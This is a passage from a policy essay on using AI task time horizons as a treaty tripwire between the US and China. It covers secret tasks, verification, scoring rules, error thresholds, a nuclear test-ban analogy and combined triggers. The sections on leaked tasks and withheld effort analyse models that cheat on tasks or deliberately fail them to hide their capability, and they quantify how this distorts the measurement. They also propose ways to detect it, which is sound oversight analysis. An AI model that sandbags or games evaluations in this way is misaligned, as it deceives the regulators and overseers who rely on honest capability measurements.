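Leaked tasks usually make a model look more capable than it is. Under a treaty, developers would want their models to look less capable, because a long measured horizon would stop their work. They could train a model to recognize the leaked tasks and fail them. A company might still train on public tasks in the ordinary way to impress customers, but that would raise the measured horizon and cause a false alarm rather than a missed danger.

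Each side could write half of the tasks and keep them secret until the test. Before the test, each side would publish a cryptographic hash of each of its tasks, a short code that doesn't reveal the task but would no longer match if anyone changed it. Officials would then draw tasks at random from both halves. Afterwards, both sides would publish the tasks used, so that anyone could check whether they were fair, and never use them again.

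Each side could still write tasks that are unusually easy for its rival's models. To check for this, both could run all the tasks on the same openly available models, some American and some Chinese. If Chinese models did much better on the American tasks than on the Chinese ones, and American models did not, the two sides would have to find out why, since the cause could be innocent, such as language or programming style.

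A low limit is easier to verify as well as safer. With a limit of 40 hours, using new tasks for every test is affordable. Getting four successful human times costs $16,000 per task, so 100 tasks cost about $1.6 million. Testing ten models four times a year this way would cost $64 million a year. With a limit of 2,000 hours, a single test with 100 tasks would cost $80 million, and people would need at least a year to complete the tasks.

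Each side also has secrets to protect when officials test its models. When METR tests open models on its private tasks, it uses only providers that promise not to keep the data, but rival states would want more than a promise. In MIRI's draft, officials run the tests on their own computers or in monitored data centres, and parties get no access to each other's models. Inspectors from both sides could watch the tests on machines with no outside connection and see the storage wiped afterwards.

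Inspectors would have to confirm that the tested model is the one the developer uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats the authenticity of evaluations as a separate goal, alongside finding chips and checking that nobody uses them for large training runs. Inspectors could compute a hash of the tested weights and compare it with hashes of the weights in the developer's data centres. This would expose a substitute model, but not a better scaffold that the developer withheld from the test.

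METR's work at Anthropic shows what companies currently accept. METR could disclose whether its findings depended on material that Anthropic had redacted, but not what that material was. A rival government is unlikely to accept conclusions on these terms. A treaty body could see everything and publish only whether the model was above the limit, which would reveal far less than a full report. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a step towards such access, a plan to host outside evaluators and give them about as much access as the company's internal risk assessment teams have.

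### The scoring rule and withheld effort

The treaty would have to define in advance what counts as a pass, because one model's horizon can change from about 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how suspicious runs are scored. METR's usual rule counts cheating as failure, which is sensible when developers want high scores. Under a treaty, it would reward a developer whose model cheats on tasks it could have done properly. A better rule is to remove the exploit and run the task again. If that isn't possible, inspectors should investigate any model that would exceed the limit if its cheating counted as success.

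The agents also need enough computing power. With a budget of $2,000 a run, the price of 40 hours of human work, running each of 100 tasks six times would cost at most $1.2 million, which is less than it would cost to time people on the tasks.

Withheld effort is a bigger threat to the measurement. Suppose a model has a true horizon of 40 hours but deliberately fails a random 30% of tasks of every length. To pass half of all tasks, it must pass 71% of those it genuinely attempts. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, it does so on tasks 8.7 hours long, so the model would appear far below the limit. If it deliberately failed half the tasks, it would have no measurable 50% horizon. An 80% horizon would be even easier to manipulate, because a model could eliminate it by deliberately failing one task in five.

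Inspectors could respond by briefly training the model on similar tasks with reinforcement learning, which would reward it for trying. They could also compare its horizon with the horizon predicted by its general benchmark scores. The two usually agree closely, so a model whose horizon was a quarter of the predicted value would stand out. Neither method is certain to work, especially if the model underperforms on everything.

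The best check is probably to examine how the developer itself uses the model. A company gains little from a powerful model that it never uses, and daily use leaves records. Inspectors could randomly sample the work that staff give to agents and see whether those agents complete tasks that the model failed in the test. If the developer refused access, the treaty could treat the model as over the limit. Under a similar rule in MIRI's draft, officials can deny a training run if they don't get enough access to the data.

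### False alarms and misses

Even with an honest test, a treaty has to specify how to treat uncertainty. Under a limit of 40 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 would pass if the treaty used the central estimate of its time horizon, 12 hours, but would fail if it used the upper bound that Cotra reported, 66 hours. A rule based on the lower bound would have let the model pass even if the central estimate had been 100 hours and the interval equally wide.

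Both kinds of mistake are costly. A false alarm stops useful work and may weaken support for the treaty, while a miss allows a dangerous model. If p is the probability that the true horizon is above the limit, F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a miss, stopping has the lower expected cost when

p > F/(F + M)

If we treat METR's interval as a range of probable values and assume the upper half follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about an 8% chance that Opus 4.6's true horizon was above 40 hours. At that probability, stopping makes sense only if a miss is more than about 11 times as bad as a false alarm.

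Each rule implies a different view of how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. With the central estimate, development stops when p reaches 50%, so the two mistakes count equally. With the upper bound of a 95% interval, it stops when p reaches 2.5%, which is right if a miss is 39 times as bad as a false alarm. Somebody who thinks a miss could lead to human extinction would consider even 39 too low, though it might not seem too low to somebody who thinks the danger begins well above 40 hours.

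The next table shows how often each rule would stop development, depending on a model's true horizon. It assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions and that the interval is as wide as the one for Opus 4.6.

| True horizon | Upper bound above 40 hours | Central estimate above 40 hours | Lower bound above 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 42% | 2% | under 1% |
| 20 hours | 81% | 14% | under 1% |
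| 40 hours | 98% | 50% | 3% |
| 80 hours | over 99% | 86% | 19% |
| 160 hours | over 99% | 98% | 58% |

In practice, the upper-bound rule lowers the 40-hour limit to about 11 hours, and the lower-bound rule raises it to about 140 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, models reach 11 hours roughly six and a half months before they reach 40 hours, and 140 hours roughly six and a half months after.

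The right rule also depends on how negotiators chose the limit. If they set it at 40 hours because they fear a 320-hour horizon, they have already allowed for a measurement that is 3.5 times too low. Using the upper bound as well would count the same error twice, so the central estimate is the better choice. If they instead believe danger begins at 40 hours, they should use the upper bound.

The choice matters less if the measurement is more precise. A tripwire only has to establish whether a model is above or below one point, so nearly all the tasks can have about that length. The treaty could simply set the limit at passing half of a set of 40-hour tasks. If the tasks are independent and β is 0.6, the uncertainty shrinks as follows:

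| Number of 40-hour tasks | 95% range for the pass rate at the limit | Corresponding error in the horizon | Cost of timing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30% to 70% | up to 4.1 times | $0.4 million |
| 100 | 40% to 60% | up to 2 times | $1.6 million |
| 400 | 45% to 55% | up to 1.4 times | $6.4 million |

Even with 100 tasks, the horizon estimate is uncertain by about one doubling in either direction, because METR's curve is so shallow. But governments could easily pay for 400 tasks, so measurement error is a weak objection to a treaty at this limit if states, rather than a small nonprofit, pay for the tests.

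### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from conducting underground nuclear tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, although neither country could accurately measure the other's yields from a distance. Scher and colleagues cite the treaty as a precedent for numerical limits in general, but it resembles a limit on time horizons even more closely than it does a limit on compute.

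Each country estimated the other's yields from earthquake waves, using a relation of the form

magnitude = a + b · log₁₀(yield)

where a depends on the rock around the explosion and b is roughly 0.75. American scientists had derived their formula largely from tests in Nevada. The rock at the main Soviet test site transmitted the waves better, so a Soviet explosion produced a higher magnitude than an American one of the same yield. If a is wrong by 0.3, the estimated yield is wrong by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of almost 380.

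In the 1980s, the US government said the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit, but many seismologists thought the estimates were too high. A shared error in human task times would be similar, and could move every horizon by a factor of about 2.3. Collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't correct either error.

The dispute eased in 1988, when each country let the other's scientists place instruments close to a nuclear test at its site. This gave them reliable yields for checking the seismic formula. A new protocol in 1990 allowed on-site measurements of larger tests, and the treaty entered into force that year. The United States and China could settle arguments about a horizon in the same way. Each could measure the same set of open models with its own methods, and the two could then compare results and agree on a correction before either had to judge the other's secret models.

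The two sides of the test ban also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not be violations, though either could ask for consultations about them. A horizon treaty could likewise require talks and another test when a model is slightly above the limit, and a halt when it is far above.

Disputes over a time-horizon limit would have to be settled faster than disputes over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. The parties observed that limit for years before the treaty entered into force, and a disputed test did not make the next one more powerful. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a model's owner could reach a horizon ten times as long during a one-year dispute.

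### What happens at the limit

A halt could cover further training of the model, training of stronger ones, and use of the model for AI research. Research use matters because a model that can do research can help build its successor even if nobody trains it further. Scher and colleagues warn that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as training, which requires more invasive inspection. The owner would also have to protect the weights from theft.

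Deciding to order a halt is likely to take much longer than carrying it out. OpenAI says its central system can stop the output of a model in training within 35 seconds of an order.

In MIRI's draft, the executive council starts with only the United States and China, and either country can veto a decision of the technical body. As written, this seems to let a country block a pause order against its own developer. The other country would still have some protection, because inspectors from both countries must approve training above the monitoring threshold. But they give that approval before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do.

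A horizon limit would be much stronger if the halt started automatically when a test showed that a model was over the limit, and continued until both countries agreed to lift it. Either country's veto would then keep a dangerous model switched off instead of keeping it running. But a country could also block its rival's work indefinitely after a false alarm, so the treaty would need to include a right to a prompt second test with new tasks.

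The treaty must also settle whether every country must stop when one crosses the threshold. If only the leader had to stop, its rival could catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Gan (2026) finds in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a paused leader stays ahead for longer than its raw lead suggests, because the follower advances partly by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes.

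Gan also finds that a pause becomes harder to sustain as computing power grows. More compute lets a secret project reach the frozen level of capability sooner, which leaves other countries less time to respond. In Gan's worked example, both sides have reason to cooperate until about month 19. Verified safety research by both sides extends this to about month 26, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about month 32. The exact months depend on the assumptions, but because growing compute shortens the time to respond, a horizon limit should probably come with a limit on compute growth.

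### Renewing the tasks without renegotiating

A treaty can't list its test tasks in its main text, because they have to be secret and will go out of date. MIRI's draft solves a similar problem by letting the technical body change definitions and methods, subject to vetoes, while amendments to the articles need the council's consensus. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons likewise leaves the details of inspections to separate agreements. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) proposes that an international agency could lower a compute limit as algorithms improve.

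A horizon limit would need such powers. MIRI's draft provides for a review conference every three years, and horizons could grow a thousandfold between two conferences at the latest doubling time. The technical body can also lower a compute limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. At the same rate, the best horizon would grow by about a fifth in those 30 days.

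New tasks can change a model's measured horizon, so the technical body would have to translate the limit from the old suite to the new one. It could test a few reference models on both and set

new limit = old limit · r

where r is the geometric mean of the ratios of the new horizons to the old ones. The reference models must have horizons close to the limit. When METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1, GPT-4's horizon fell from 9 minutes to 4, while Claude Opus 4.5's stayed at about five hours. Using both models would make r about 0.67 and lower a 40-hour limit to 27 hours. Using only Opus 4.5 would leave it at 40. The second answer is better, because GPT-4's results on very short tasks contain little information about 40-hour ones.

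The adjustment lets each country argue for a higher limit whenever its own models are close to the old one. The two sides could reduce this risk by choosing the reference models and the formula before anyone writes the new tasks. They could also let the technical body lower the limit on its own but require both governments to approve an increase.

### Alone, combined or as a prompt for inspection

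A horizon would be a poor tripwire on its own. It mostly covers software tasks, depends on honest testing, and can't be used to detect undeclared models. Adding a compute limit helps because chips are easier to count and a state can apply the limit before training starts. But a compute limit alone can miss dangerous small models and flag harmless large ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) concludes that compute is at best an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look.

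A third trigger could measure how much AI contributes to AI research. Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Such a measure tracks the danger more directly than a software test does. But companies define it differently and produce the data themselves, so inspectors would have to standardize the definition and check the data.

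Suppose that horizon, compute and research each have a trigger that misses 30% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, and that their mistakes are independent. Suppose also that an inspection correctly judges 90% of the models sent to it. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how the possible rules compare:

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models stopped |
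|---|---|---|
| Horizon alone stops development | 30% | 10% |
| Any of the three triggers stops development | 3% | 27% |
| Two of the three triggers stop development | 22% | 3% |
| Horizon alone prompts an inspection, which decides | 37% | 1% |
| Any of the three triggers prompts an inspection, which decides | 12% | 3% |

A treaty that lets any one trigger prompt an inspection stops about as few harmless models as one that requires two triggers, but it misses only about half as many dangerous ones. This approach works well because a false alarm usually leads only to an inspection. An automatic halt would be safer if inspectors were easily fooled or if one government could delay them for months.

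The benefit of combining triggers depends on their failing for different reasons. Time horizons and general benchmark scores rise so closely together that using both would add little, and a model that withholds effort on one would probably do so on the other. Chip counts and records of real work don't depend on how a model behaves in a test.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a similar role for compute, as a threshold above which development requires audits and oversight. A horizon could supply a second reason for an audit. It could also help states keep the compute limit up to date, as Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest for capability tests in general. If the best model trained at the limit has a horizon of h hours and the states want no more than H, the new compute limit should be about

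old limit · (H/h)^2.2

The exponent is 1 divided by 0.454. If a model had twice the permitted horizon, states would cut the compute limit by a factor of about 4.6, and if it had four times, by a factor of about 21. The exponent would magnify an error in the measured horizon in the same way, but states would use the measurement only to adjust a limit that inspectors can check by counting chips.
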